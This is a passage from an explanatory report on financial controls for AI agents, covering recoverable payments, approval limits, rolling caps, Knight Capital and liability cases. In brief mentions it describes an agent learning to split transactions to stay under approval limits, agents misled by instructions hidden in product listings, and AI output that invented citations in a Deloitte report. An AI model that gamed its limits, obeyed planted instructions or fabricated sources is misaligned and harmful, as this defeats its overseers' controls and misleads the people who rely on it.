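In August 2020 Citibank meant to send $7.8 million in interest to lenders of the cosmetics company Revlon. It also sent them about $894 million of its own money, repaying in full a loan not due for another three years. The case is an unusually well-documented test of how much a bank can recover from known, solvent recipients, although no AI system was involved. The facts come from the 2022 opinion of the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit.

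Some lenders were swapping into a new Revlon loan, and Citibank, which handled payments on the old one, had to pay out the interest accrued so far. The easiest way to do this in its software was to enter the transaction as if Revlon were paying off the whole loan, and to send the principal to an internal "wash account" so that it never left the bank. By default, the software wired everything out. To prevent that, staff had to tick three boxes and enter the wash account number for each, but the employee who set up the payment ticked only one.

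Citibank's "six-eye" procedure required three people to agree. The maker entered the payment, the checker verified it, and a senior manager gave final approval by email, noting that the principal was "going to wash". All three wrongly believed that ticking one box was enough to send it there. The checker then saw a warning that funds would leave the bank, but it didn't show the amount. Since the interest was supposed to go out, the checker clicked "yes".

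The checker's routine reconciliation of the previous day's transactions revealed the mistake at about nine the next morning. Staff first suspected a software fault, and the first requests to return the money went out at about 2:25 p.m. Managers acting for some 200 lenders returned about $385 million. Ten other managers, whose clients had received about $500 million, refused.

An estimate of *a* based on market custom would have been close to 100%. American Banker's *Citigroup wins appeal in $500 million Revlon transfer case* quotes a brief in which the loan market's trade association said that participants routinely return incorrect payments. But these recipients had good reasons to keep the money. Revlon owed it to them and looked deeply insolvent, so its loans were trading at 20 to 30 cents on the dollar. Most of the ten had also just authorised a lawsuit against Revlon and Citibank over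 an earlier deal. A company that relies on a supplier's goodwill should ask whether the supplier is in financial trouble or thinks the company owes it money.

Citibank sued within days, and the court temporarily barred the ten from disposing of the money, which kept s high during the case. In 2021 the trial judge ruled that they could keep the money, because New York law lets creditors keep a mistaken payment of what a borrower owes them if they neither caused the mistake nor had notice of it. The payments had matched the debt to the penny. In September 2022 the appeals court vacated that judgment, holding that the lenders had notice of the mistake and were not yet entitled to repayment.

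Even then, the money took months to come back. The two sides settled in December 2022, when about three-quarters of the mistaken payments had been returned (Insurance Journal, 2022). American Banker's *Citigroup's $900 million Revlon blunder ends with a dismissal after bank's victory* reports that the last holdouts agreed to return their share of the remaining $504 million.

So r was about 43% when Citibank asked for the money back and close to 100% after 28 months. At an illustrative interest rate of 3%, waiting that long for $504 million costs about $35 million, before legal fees. Citibank could afford to wait, but a smaller company that needs the cash to pay wages next month should count only what it expects to have back by then, even if a court might award more later.

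### Building in a way back

According to the law firm Faegre Drinker, the trial court suggested that banks send a notice before each payment. The notice would give the exact amount and state that it covers interest only, and that anything more is a mistake the recipient can't keep. This costs almost nothing and makes it much harder for recipients to claim they didn't know an overpayment was a mistake. It works only on recipients who care about winning in court, so it does little against fraudsters.

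Holding periods work better against fraud, and their cost depends mostly on how many payments they delay. Suppose a company makes 200 payments a month of $10,000 each, and loses $3 of early-payment discount on each payment it delays by a day. Holding all of them for a day costs $600 a month. If only four go to new or recently changed bank details, holding just those costs $12 and still covers every payment where someone has altered the details. For the hold to work, the company has to phone the supplier during that day.

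The receiving bank can also hold a payment. On FedNow, it can accept a payment without posting it to the customer's account, and should then report by the end of the next business day whether it will release, block or reject the payment. If it rejects the payment, it must return the money. The sender can't demand a hold, and holds make honest recipients wait a day for an "instant" payment.

With escrow, a third party holds the money until some condition is met, such as delivery of the goods, so the company no longer depends on the supplier's willingness to give a refund. The company pays a fee for this, and the supplier may charge more because it gets its money later. The escrow agent also has to be able to check the condition. It can easily confirm that a machine has arrived, but the company and the supplier may disagree about whether software works properly, and neither has the money during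 the dispute.

Sending a small first instalment limits how much a company can lose by mistake. The company could send $50,000 of the million, call the supplier on a phone number already on file to confirm that it arrived, and then send the rest. A fraudster would get at most 5% of the money. The company would pay a second transfer fee and perhaps wait an extra day. If it instead asks for confirmation by replying to the email that supplied the new bank details, a fraudster can falsely confirm and receive the full million. Freshfields describes a similar safeguard for AI agents, a wallet that the user funds in advance and the agent can spend from without further approval. The loss can't exceed the balance, but the money sits idle until the agent spends it, and the agent stops when the money runs out.

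Provisional credit lets the recipient use money before the payment is certain. US cheques have long worked this way. If a Federal Reserve Bank doesn't receive final payment for a cheque, it takes the amount back from the bank that sent it in. The customer gets the money sooner, and the bank carries the risk that the customer has spent it. Consumers who send money abroad have similar protection. The Federal Reserve's *Commentary on Regulation J* explains that a bank must honour a consumer's right to cancel such a transfer even when the bank has no right to reverse the Fedwire payment behind it. In that case, r is 100% for the consumer, while the bank may recover nothing.

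### Who bears the loss when an agent pays

It is unclear whether the user of an AI agent has any such protection. Pinsent Masons' *What new rules for agentic AI in payments might look like* notes that UK rules leave it unclear whether the loss falls on the consumer who deployed the agent, its developer, the payment provider or the merchant. Payment providers are generally liable for unauthorised transactions, but a person who gives an agent £100 a month to spend hasn't specifically authorised any single purchase. The firm suggests that regulators might instead ask whether the user authorised the agent to act within certain limits and whether the transaction fell within them. If it didn't, whoever deployed the AI might have to take some responsibility.

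That test would work fairly well for an agent that overspends, but less well for one that stays within its limits and still gets the payment wrong, for instance by paying a convincing fake invoice for £80. Freshfields suggests that the UK's fraud reimbursement scheme may indicate how regulators would divide such losses. Pinsent Masons expects that the scheme will need to be extended to cover manipulated agents, for example those misled by instructions hidden in a product listing. Neither idea obviously covers an agent that misreads a genuine invoice and pays ten times the amount due, because no fraud is involved.

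The existing US categories fit agents just as awkwardly. Under Nacha's rules, a payment is unauthorised if a thief takes over the account and sends it, but authorised if the account holder sends it to an impostor. A payment that an agent is tricked into sending to a fake supplier looks much more like the second kind. A company that gave the agent its bank credentials would struggle to argue that it hadn't authorised the payment.

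New rules may make it easier for consumers to undo an AI agent's actions. Pinsent Masons expects that the rules could include cooling-off periods and rights to pause or reverse what an agent has done. There are practical problems as well as legal ones. *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn* (Pape, 2026) reports a warning from two industry leaders that banks did not build their fraud and identity controls for software acting as the customer.

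Until regulators or courts settle the matter, a company should assume that it bears the whole loss from its agent's payments, and leave any reimbursement out of its estimate of r. Freshfields advises financial institutions to consider sharing the risk by contract with agent developers, and a company buying an agent could ask for the same. Such a contract only helps if the developer can pay, and a start-up that has sold the same faulty agent to 500 companies may face all their claims in the same week.

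## Size limits and materiality

Most companies use a payment's size to decide who must approve it, so small payments pass and large ones go to someone senior. Few first estimate how much of the payment they could recover. Size limits work fairly well for a clerk who makes 30 decisions a day, but an AI agent can make thousands, and it can lose a company millions through payments that are each within its approval limit.

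### Three meanings of "material"

People in finance use the word "material" in three senses that are easy to confuse. An error in published accounts is material if it is large or important enough to change what a reasonable reader would decide. A use of AI is material if the firm depends heavily on it, though the Financial Stability Board, which monitors the global financial system, has its own definition of this sense. Informally, a payment or loan is material if it exceeds somebody's approval limit.

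A company that uses one figure to set approval limits, judge the importance of an AI model and decide what is material in its accounts will get at least some of them wrong. A model that screens £40 card payments may be among a bank's most important uses of AI, although none of its decisions comes near an approval limit. A manufacturer may require a director's signature on a £200,000 payment that would never matter to its investors. A £50,000 mistake in the accounts can alarm a lender, even at a company where department heads can spend that much without approval.

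### Materiality in published accounts

The US legal definition of materiality comes from the Supreme Court's *TSC Industries, Inc. v. Northway, Inc.* (1976). National Industries owned 34% of TSC, and TSC's board proposed selling all of TSC's assets to National. A shareholder complained that the document asking for shareholders' votes left out important facts, including that National's president also chaired TSC's board. The appeals court had treated a fact as material if a reasonable shareholder "might" consider it important. The Supreme Court thought this bar was too low and required a substantial likelihood that a reasonable shareholder would consider the fact important, because it would significantly alter the "total mix" of information available. The Court feared that with a lower bar, managers worried about being sued would "bury the shareholders in an avalanche of trivial information".

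Twelve years later, in *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), the U.S. Supreme Court applied this test to events that may never happen. Basic had publicly denied three times that it was negotiating a merger before its board backed an offer of $46 a share. Shareholders who had sold in the meantime sued. The company argued that merger talks become material only when the two sides agree on price and structure. The Court rejected that rule because treating any single fact as decisive will cover either too much or too little. Instead, it weighed the probability of the event against its magnitude. For example, a 10% chance of a takeover that would raise the share price by half is worth 5% of the price on average, and most investors would want to know about it.

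The test resembles the expected-loss arithmetic for payments and shares some of its weaknesses. NYU Law's *Basic Inc. v. Levinson, 485 U.S. 224 (1988)* points out that multiplying probability by magnitude doesn't establish how large the product has to be. It also warns that juries may misjudge the probability because they know what happened. Managers who investigate an agent's mistake have the same problem, since a fraud looks more predictable after the money is gone.

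Accountants had long used a simpler rule that an error of less than 5% was usually immaterial. The SEC, the US securities regulator, said that by the late 1990s more companies were using "immaterial" adjustments to manage their reported earnings. In response, its *Staff Accounting Bulletin No. 99* (1999) said that a 5% threshold is acceptable as a first step but can't replace a full analysis. The bulletin gives the staff's interpretation and is not a binding rule. Thomson Reuters' *No Need to Change SEC Guidance on Materiality* (2024) reports that experts reviewing it after 25 years still saw no reason to change it.

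The bulletin lists ways in which a small error may still be material. It may turn a loss into a profit, hide a change in the earnings trend or a failure to meet analysts' forecasts, or affect a part of the business that management has described as important. It may also increase managers' bonuses, conceal an illegal transaction, or hide a breach of regulations or of a loan agreement. Suppose a company has promised its bank to keep its debt below three times its annual profit. It owes £29.9 million and reports a profit of £10 million, so it appears to comply. If an agent has overstated that profit by £50,000, or about 0.5%, the true ratio is slightly above three and the company has broken its promise. No approval limit based on the size of the entry would reliably catch this. The software would need information on how close the company is to breaching the loan condition.

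Under the bulletin, companies should also consider misstatements both individually and together. They can't excuse a material error because another offsets it. If an agent books £2 million of next year's sales and £2 million of next year's costs this year, the profit is right but the revenue is wrong. The bulletin is more lenient about record-keeping, where insignificant errors from systems in normal operation generally don't make a company's books inaccurate. But failing to correct an error is unlikely to be reasonable when the correction costs little. This matters for AI because software that has made 2,000 small errors can often correct them in minutes once someone has found the cause.

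Auditors do need a number to plan their work. The FRC's *ISA (UK and Ireland) 320 Materiality in planning and performing an audit* says they often start from a percentage of a benchmark, such as profit. For the company above, 5% of its £10 million profit gives a materiality of £500,000 for the accounts as a whole. The auditor then sets a lower working figure, called performance materiality. The accountant Hemlata Jhawar explains in training slides that this reduces the chance that undetected and uncorrected errors together exceed the overall amount.

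Suppose the auditor designs tests to find errors of £300,000 instead of £500,000. Tests set at £500,000 could miss a £400,000 error in the stock figure and a £350,000 error in unpaid customer bills, which add up to £750,000. Tests set at £300,000 should find both, but they could still miss two errors of £290,000. The lower figure therefore makes it less likely, but not impossible, that missed errors add up to a material amount.

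Neither figure would make a good approval limit. A £290,000 fraud harms the company even if it would not change any investor's decision. But agents need a safeguard like the auditor's against many small errors adding up.

### Ten thousand decisions under the limit

Suppose an agent may issue refunds of up to £1,000 without approval. If it issues 10,000 refunds of £500 each in a month, it pays out £5 million without anyone being required to approve a payment.

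The danger depends on whether the AI's errors are related. If each of 10,000 refunds has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, about 100 will be wrong, and the company can budget for them. If the errors instead come from a shared flaw that has a 1% chance of occurring each month, such as a software update that misreads the refund policy, most months will have no errors, but in a month with the flaw every refund will be wrong.

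| | Independent errors | One shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Average value of wrong refunds | £50,000 a month | £50,000 a month |
| Usual result | £40,000 to £60,000 in 95% of months | Nothing in 99% of months |
| Bad result | About £66,000, once in 1,000 months | £5 million, once in 100 months |

The averages are the same, but the standard deviation, a measure of how much the monthly result varies, is 100 times as large with the shared flaw. The company learns little about that flaw from a successful pilot. A month of 10,000 correct refunds is strong evidence against a 1% rate of independent errors, but it counts as only one observation when a flaw affects either all of the refunds or none.

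Real agents make both kinds of error, and flaws often affect only one group of cases, such as refunds in euros. Fifty copies of the same model are likely to repeat the same mistake. A team of 50 clerks can also share a flaw, for instance if they all follow the same faulty manual, but they work more slowly and one of them may notice it.

### A ceiling on each action and a cap on the total

*AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (Aldridge and Krawciw, 2026) proposes two limits on agents that deal with customers. The first is a fixed ceiling on the value of any single action, such as a refund or a change to a credit limit. The agent may act alone at or below the ceiling, but anything larger goes to a person, however confident the agent is. The second is a cap on the total value of the agent's actions over a moving period, such as the past 24 hours. An agent that breaches the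 cap may not act alone again until people have reviewed what happened.

One reason to apply the ceiling regardless of an agent's confidence is that the agent can be confident and wrong. For example, it may read an ambiguous message as a request for something the customer doesn't want. If estimates of the chance of error were perfectly reliable, a fixed ceiling would waste people's time on approving large actions that were almost certainly right. But models tend to overstate their confidence, so the ceiling is useful because it limits the damage from one mistake.

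Aldridge and Krawciw would set a lower money ceiling for an agent that executes its own decisions than for one that only drafts them. They want someone outside the agent's development team to set and review the ceiling. They would score actions without a price, such as suspending an account, by severity. They ran simulations of other controls but did not test either of these limits. As one supporting case, they cite a ruling that held Air Canada liable for what its chatbot told a customer, but this example does not fit a money ceiling well because the chatbot gave wrong advice and released no money.

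If a £300,000 cap applies to each calendar day, an agent could issue £300,000 of refunds just before midnight and another £300,000 just after. A cap over a moving 24-hour period would stop it after the first £300,000.

If the agent above works 20 days a month, it normally refunds £250,000 a day, so a daily cap of £300,000 leaves some room for busy days. If a fault made it pay every refund repeatedly, the cap would stop it at £300,000. But if a fault sent the normal number of refunds to the wrong accounts, the total would stay at £250,000 a day and the cap would never take effect. The company needs a narrower cap for that fault, such as £10,000 a day to accounts that customers have just changed, which would stop the agent after 20 of these refunds.

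Several agents can also share a flaw. If five agents use the same model and each has a cap of £300,000, one bad update from the supplier could cost £1.5 million in a day. Aldridge and Krawciw therefore recommend monitoring the total across such agents as well.

### Knight Capital

On 1 August 2012, the American broker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million because nothing stopped its order-sending software from trading. The software used no AI, but it traded too fast for anyone to approve its trades. The following account comes from the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order that Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

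Knight handled about 10% of trading in US-listed shares. One of its systems took customers' orders and split them into smaller ones to send to the exchanges. An old function in the system, called Power Peg, counted the shares traded and stopped when the customer's order was filled. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code in place. In 2005 it moved the counting step to another part of the program and never retested Power Peg, which would no longer stop when an order was filled.

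Knight began installing new code on the system's eight servers on 27 July 2012 to prepare for a New York Stock Exchange programme that opened on 1 August. The new code reused the switch that had once turned on Power Peg. A technician missed one of the eight servers, and nobody checked the work.

Between about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August and the market open at 9:30, an internal system sent staff 97 emails about an error, "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these emails as alerts, and nobody acted on them. When trading began, the eighth server started sending orders to the exchanges for customers whose orders it had already filled. Staff tried to find the fault while the system was still trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which caused those servers to run Power Peg too.

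In about 45 minutes, Knight Capital's trading system turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 stocks and had sold short about $3.15 billion of shares in the other 74. The loss nearly bankrupted the firm, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital's massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013).

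The average trade was for about 100 shares, so a limit on the size of each trade would have been almost useless. More relevant was the $2 million maximum position on the account where the unwanted shares accumulated, but Knight hadn't connected this limit to the software that sent the orders. If positions and losses grew at an even pace, the positions grew by about $2.5 million a second, and a connected limit would have stopped the system in under a second, with a loss of about $140,000. Even a much higher cap of $100 million would have taken effect after about 40 seconds and kept the loss to around $7 million.

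A cap on Knight's net position would have been much less effective, because the value of the shares it had bought exceeded that of the shares it had sold by only $350 million, about a twentieth of the $6.65 billion at risk.

Senior staff saw the position growing when the market opened. But their monitoring screen showed trades only after they had happened, didn't display the limits, raised no automatic alerts and fell behind when trading was heavy. The account also held positions from several sources, so staff couldn't quickly tell where the new ones came from. Watching throughout didn't help because they had neither a clear signal nor instructions on when to disconnect the system.

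Knight had broken a rule that the SEC had adopted less than two years earlier. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) requires brokers with direct access to exchanges to have controls that keep orders within pre-set totals for each customer and for the firm. The controls must also block duplicate orders and orders whose price or size looks wrong, either individually or over a short period. The SEC found that Knight had no automatic control tied to a firm-wide capital limit and didn't compare the orders leaving the system with those entering it. Knight did restrict order prices, but not for orders that arrived before the market opened, as these 212 had. Knight paid $12 million in the SEC's first case under the rule.

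The SEC also found that a simple second check of the installation could have prevented the episode. A single human approval before the new code went live would therefore have been very useful, but human approval would not have worked as a check on 4 million trades. Knight had already had a warning in October 2011, when it lost nearly $7.5 million after one of its trading desks used leftover test data in live trading. It fixed that problem without asking whether its other systems could send mistaken orders.

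### Choosing the level

A connected limit doesn't help if it is too high. The SEC's *Merrill Lynch Charged With Trading Controls Failures That Led to Mini-Flash Crashes* (2016) describes a limit of 5 million shares per order on a stock that traded about 79,000 shares a day. Fortune (2016) describes another case in which a trader feared that an order to sell 400,000 shares hadn't gone through, and entered a second one for 150,000 without cancelling the first. Merrill's limit for that stock was 10 million shares, so it blocked neither order. The price fell from more than $90 to one cent in less than a second.

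Regulators give little guidance on where to set a size limit. Mondaq, which publishes law firms' notes, reports that SEC staff leave the threshold to a broker's "reasonable business judgment". To set an approval limit, a company can start from the cost of a review. With the figures used earlier, where 0.5% of payments are wrong and a $50 review catches 60% of errors, a review pays for itself once the potential loss after recoveries exceeds about $16,700. That is the right approval limit if none of the money is recoverable. If the company expects to get 85% back, and recovery costs little, the limit rises to about $111,000. Because recoverability varies by payment method, a single limit will be too strict for some methods and too loose for others.

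The cumulative cap should depend on how much the company can afford to lose before someone intervenes. If it can bear a loss of £60,000 and expects to recover 80% of wrong refunds, it can set the cap at £300,000. If fraudsters are receiving the money and only 6% is recoverable, the cap falls to about £64,000, which is less than the agent's normal daily total. This is another reason to put a separate, lower cap on refunds to recently changed accounts.

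### Splitting

Anyone who knows the limit can stay under it by dividing a transaction. A manager with a £1,000 limit who wants a £1,800 laptop can ask the supplier for two invoices of £900. An agent could learn to do the same if its developers reward it for completing tasks without delay. It may also split purchases without trying to avoid the limit, for instance because it creates one payment per delivery. Knight's system was designed to split orders, so checks on incoming orders gave little information about the total it sent out.

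Companies can make splitting harder by applying the limit to the total for each supplier, customer or contract over a period. This requires good records, since a fraudster can use several companies with the same owner, or wait until the period ends. Companies can also look for an unusual number of transactions just below the limit. If an agent makes 400 payments between £900 and £1,000 but only 30 between £1,000 and £1,100, someone should find out why, although some clustering is innocent because many suppliers charge £999.

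Companies can also be tempted to misstate earnings by just less than a percentage threshold. Staff Accounting Bulletin 99 says investors would generally care about this practice, even though each misstatement looks immaterial by size.

### Too many approvals

A company might lower its approval limit because small transactions can add up to large totals. Reducing the refund limit from £1,000 to £400 would send all 10,000 refunds to a person. At three minutes each, that is 500 hours a month, enough work for at least three full-time employees. If 1% of refunds are wrong and reviewers catch 60% of those, each review prevents an average loss of at most £3, when none of the money is recoverable. Three minutes of staff time at £40 an hour costs £2. The reviews then save slightly more than they cost, but the gain disappears if the catch rate falls to 40%, which is plausible for someone reading thousands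 of near-identical refunds.

Reviewers can find many flaws by checking a random sample of refunds instead of every one. Suppose a flaw makes every refund wrong and a reviewer has a 60% chance of spotting it in each one. Checking five refunds a day would give the reviewer about a 99% chance of finding the flaw within a day. If the flaw affects only one refund in ten, the reviewer needs to check about 50 to have a 95% chance of finding it. Both figures assume that missing the error once doesn't make the reviewer more likely to miss it again. If the documents that the reviewer sees don't show the flaw, checking all 10,000 refunds won't reveal it.

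Caps can flood approvers with requests too. If the agent reaches its cap on the busiest day of the year, hundreds of legitimate refunds may need one manager's approval. It would be better to first ask the manager whether the high volume has a known cause, such as a product recall, and to show a sample of the refunds. If there is a good reason, the manager can raise the cap for the day.

That power needs its own controls. FINRA's *Market Access Rule*, guidance from the body that oversees US brokers, describes firms that lacked adequate procedures for approving or justifying changes to their limits during the day, or for making sure that temporary increases ended. The simplest remedy is for the software to restore the old limit at a set time, so that nobody has to remember.

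## Judgement and reliance by outsiders

Approval limits send large decisions to senior people, who are supposed to be able to tell a good recommendation from a bad one. That is hard with a forecast of loan losses, because they can't yet compare it with the actual losses.

### A provision with two defensible answers

Suppose a bank has lent £2bn and has to publish a provision, the amount it sets aside for loans that borrowers won't repay. An AI system estimates that 2% of the loans will default over the next year, and that the bank will lose 45% of the money on those loans after selling any collateral. The provision is

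£2bn × 2% × 45% = £18m

A credit officer who expects a weaker economy puts the default rate at 2.6%, which gives £23.4m. Neither figure contains an arithmetical error. The provision is a judgement-heavy decision because the £5.4m gap comes entirely from a disagreement about the future, which nobody can settle from the bank's documents on the day the accounts come out.

An approver can still check parts of it, such as whether the £2bn agrees with the ledger and whether the system left out any loans. Those checks are worth doing, but £18m and £23.4m would both pass them.

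Waiting a year provides only weak evidence about which default estimate is better. If the £2bn consists of 4,000 loans of £500,000 each, the AI system's estimate implies 80 defaults and the credit officer's implies 104. Suppose 92 borrowers default. Even if borrowers defaulted independently, the standard deviation would be about nine or ten, so 92 is compatible with both estimates. Borrowers also tend to default together in a recession, which makes a single year even weaker evidence. The 45% takes longer to test, because the bank may spend years recovering what it can from each default.

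A track record is therefore hard to build. The irrecoverable million-dollar payment required a run of 1,500 error-free cases. A bank that publishes a provision every quarter would need 375 years to collect that many results. It can learn faster by comparing forecasts for individual loans with what happened to them, but those outcomes are not independent because all the loans went through the same economy.

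### What auditors ask of an estimate

Auditors have long had to assess figures like this, and their standards describe what people can check when no right answer is available. The international standard is ISA 540 (Revised), which AASC's *Philippine Standard on Auditing 540 (Revised)* reproduces for use in the Philippines. Auditors of US-listed companies follow *AS 2501*, written by their regulator, the PCAOB. Under both standards, auditors can use one or more of three approaches: test how the company made the estimate, make their own estimate, or look at what happened after the date of the accounts. Under ISA 540, more uncertain estimates require more persuasive evidence.

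Testing the company's process mostly means testing its assumptions. The PCAOB tells auditors to identify the significant ones, including any that are open to manipulation or that greatly affect the estimate when changed slightly. The default rate meets both criteria, and each extra tenth of a percentage point adds £0.9m to the provision. For the most uncertain estimates, auditors must also understand how managers worked out the effect of other reasonably likely assumptions.

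An auditor's estimate may be a range. If the evidence supports anything from £19m to £24m and the bank reports £18m, the £1m distance to the nearest end is a misstatement under ISA 540. The range can be several times the auditor's materiality, especially in banking and insurance. For example, a bank with £50m of profit might have a materiality of £2.5m, less than half the gap between the two provisions above. It is then more important for the bank to tell readers how uncertain its figure is.

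Auditors must also look for bias across assumptions that each seem reasonable. ISA 540 gives the example of managers who have a sensible range for each of several assumptions and always choose the most favourable end. Suppose the reasonable range is 2% to 2.6% for defaults and 40% to 50% for the loss on each. Taking the low end of both gives estimated losses of £16m, while the midpoints give £20.7m. With AI, a manager can easily run a model on 20 slightly different economic scenarios and submit the lowest result, and a reviewer who sees only that run may find nothing wrong.

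Under ISA 540, auditors have to review how earlier estimates turned out, but a difference between the estimate and the outcome isn't necessarily an error. If losses reach £25m because a large local employer closed in June, the December provision may still have been reasonable. But if the employer had announced the closure in November, the bank should have taken it into account. In its *ISA 540 (Revised) Post-Implementation Survey* (2026), IFAC, the global body representing the accountancy profession that does these reviews, agreed that changing conditions make them difficult and that the effort outweighs the perceived benefit for assessing audit risk. A bank can make the comparison with less effort for an AI system by running it again on old data, though a newer language model may have been trained on text describing how the year turned out.

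Auditors often fall short of these requirements. IOSCO's *International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board’s Post Implementation Review* (2026), a letter from securities regulators, reports that inspectors found problems with estimates in about 16–22% of the listed-company audits they inspected in the five years to 2025, an improvement on the previous five years. Inspectors tend to pick riskier audits, so the rate across all audits is probably lower. In PCAOB's *Audit Focus* (2025), staff say that auditors at firms that audit smaller companies commonly only ask managers questions or redo their calculations. Redoing the calculation would have confirmed both £18m and £23.4m. The staff also warn that auditors may anchor on management's figure and give too much weight to evidence that supports it.

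AI can make assumptions harder to find. IFAC warns that "black box" models may be difficult for auditors to understand and challenge. If a system produces the £18m figure directly from loan files, without an explicit default rate, a reviewer can't ask why the rate is 2%.

ISA 540 notes that companies find it harder to design effective controls over subjectivity than over complexity. Controls over subjectivity may need more manual steps, which managers can more easily bypass, ignore or override. So a determined manager can most easily defeat human approval in the decisions that most need a person's judgement. One safeguard the standard describes for large financial institutions is an independent valuation unit, staffed by people whose pay doesn't depend on the products they value.

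### Why reliance by outsiders matters separately

If the bank uses the £18m figure only for internal planning, it can easily change it next week. Once the bank publishes the figure, investors may buy shares at a price based on it and another bank may use it to set the terms of a loan, and a later correction won't undo those decisions.

Outsiders also know less about the figure than the people who produced it. The bank's staff may know that the model was trained on data from ten years without a recession, and be wary of its answer. An investor sees £18m in a set of accounts and has to trust that someone competent questioned it. The bank usually doesn't know who these readers are, so it can't contact them directly when it finds a mistake.

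Whether outsiders will rely on an AI's output is a separate question from how much judgement it requires. Suppose a bank's chatbot tells a customer that repaying a mortgage early is free, when the fee is £6,000. Any employee could have checked the contract in a minute, but the customer may have signed for a new mortgage elsewhere by the time the bank corrects the answer. An internal sales forecast may rest almost entirely on judgement and still need little approval, because managers can revise it before anyone outside the company has acted on it.

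### Who can sue over a wrong statement

Judges have deliberately limited who can sue over a wrong statement, so the damages a company would owe are a poor guide to the total harm, and therefore to how careful the company should be.

The classic American case is *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931). An accounting firm had certified accounts showing that Fred Stern & Co., a rubber importer, was worth about $1m. The company was insolvent, and its books included more than $700,000 of invented customer debts. The accountants supplied 32 copies of the balance sheet and knew that Stern would show them to lenders, but did not know which ones. Ultramares lent money relying on the accounts and lost it. New York's highest court refused to hold the accountants liable to Ultramares for carelessness. Judge Cardozo feared liability "in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class".

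The court did let Ultramares pursue a claim for fraud. Accountants may be liable for fraud if they certify that something is true to their own knowledge when they have no such knowledge. A person who signs off AI-drafted accounts without reading them could face a similar accusation.

*Hedley Byrne v Heller* (1964) widened liability for careless statements in English law. An advertising agency asked whether a client, Easipower, could pay its bills. Easipower's bank gave a favourable reference, free of charge and "without responsibility", and the agency lost about £17,000 when Easipower failed. The House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, held that people can owe a duty of care to someone with whom they have no contract, if they take responsibility for a statement and the other person reasonably relies on it. The bank was not liable because of its disclaimer. Later legislation allows UK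 courts to disregard unreasonable disclaimers, so a chatbot's warning that it can make mistakes may not protect its owner.

*Caparo v Dickman* (1990) limited the duty of care for negligent statements. Caparo bought shares in the electronics company Fidelity and then took it over. It complained that audited accounts showing a £1.3m profit should have shown a loss of more than £400,000. The House of Lords held that the auditors owed Caparo no duty as an investor, because the purpose of a company audit is to let shareholders as a body supervise the managers. A duty requires foreseeable harm, a close enough relationship, and circumstances that make liability fair, just and reasonable. The person making the statement generally has to know that it will reach a particular person or group and that they will probably rely on it for a particular kind of transaction.

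On this reasoning, a bank is more likely to be liable in negligence for an AI-drafted credit reference sent to one named lender than for a provision read by 100,000 investors, although the provision could do far more damage. Securities law gives investors some protection but is lenient about judgement. In *Fait v. Regions Financial* (2011), a US appeals court treated a bank's loan-loss reserve as an opinion, so investors had to show that the bank didn't believe its own figure. The US Supreme Court added in *Omnicare* (2015) that a sincere opinion can still mislead if the company omits facts about how it reached that opinion, and those facts conflict with what a reasonable investor would expect. A bank that publishes the AI system's £18m figure may therefore avoid liability if losses turn out higher, but may be at greater risk if nobody there had looked into the 2%.

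### Invented footnotes and a bereavement fare

Two recent cases involved AI statements that someone could easily have checked before release. Neither comes from finance, but banks and accounting firms produce similar documents and run similar chatbots.

In July 2025 an Australian government department published a report by the accounting and consulting firm Deloitte on a computer system that enforces conditions on welfare payments. The government paid AU$440,000 for it, according to Associated Press' *Deloitte to partially refund Australian govt for AI errors in report* (2025). Deloitte's report included a made-up quotation from a court judgment and references to academic papers that don't exist. Paoli (2025), in *Deloitte was caught using AI in $290,000 report*, describes how Chris Rudge, a Sydney University researcher, found the errors after reading that a law professor there had written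 a book he had never heard of.

Deloitte gave its explanation in a letter that the Australian Department of Finance later released in *FOI 25-26/084*. It said staff had used AI at the end of the project for two "publishing related tasks": shortening an existing summary of a court case, and completing and formatting the citations from a list of sources. Staff reviewed the output and corrected some errors but missed others. A firm that set its level of review by the difficulty of the task would probably give footnotes little review. But readers use footnotes to decide whether to trust the rest of a report, and anyone with a library catalogue could have caught the invented books.

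The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations had agreed to the use of AI to analyse computer code. In letters included in its *Documents released under FOI*, the department complained that Deloitte never told it that AI had caused the errors, although Deloitte had told the finance ministry otherwise. The department demanded the last instalment back, A$97,587.11, or about 22% of the fee. Deloitte repaid it and maintained that its findings and recommendations were unaffected.

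In Deloitte's *Apology* (2025), sent that October, the firm's chief executive accepted that Deloitte had not followed appropriate review and oversight processes. This is hard to reconcile with the earlier letter, which described the review as consistent with the firm's training and policies. Whichever account is right, someone reading the report in July could not have known how well anyone had checked it. The government published a corrected version in October 2025, and the page for the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations' *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025) lists further corrections from February 2026. The refund went to the client and did not compensate anyone else who had relied on the original.

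The other case, the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), is a small-claims decision from British Columbia. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could claim the discount within 90 days of the ticket's issue. It also linked to a page on the airline's website that ruled out claims after travel. Moffatt paid C$1,630.36 for two flights and applied for the discount, which Air Canada refused.

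The tribunal found Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation. The airline owed its customer a duty of care, had not taken reasonable care to ensure the chatbot was accurate, and had caused the customer a loss when he reasonably relied on its answer. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what the chatbot told people. The tribunal member called this "a remarkable submission" and held that the chatbot was just part of the airline's website, and that customers did not have to check one part of the site against another. The airline had to pay C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

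Air Canada had admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and planned to update it, which would help later customers. But Moffatt had already flown, and the tribunal accepted that Moffatt would not have taken the last-minute trip at full price.

The ruling is a modest precedent. The legal scholar Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, called it a low-level decision with a rather superficial analysis. Air Canada also tried to rely on its contract terms without giving the tribunal a copy. A bank's lawyers would be unlikely to make that mistake.

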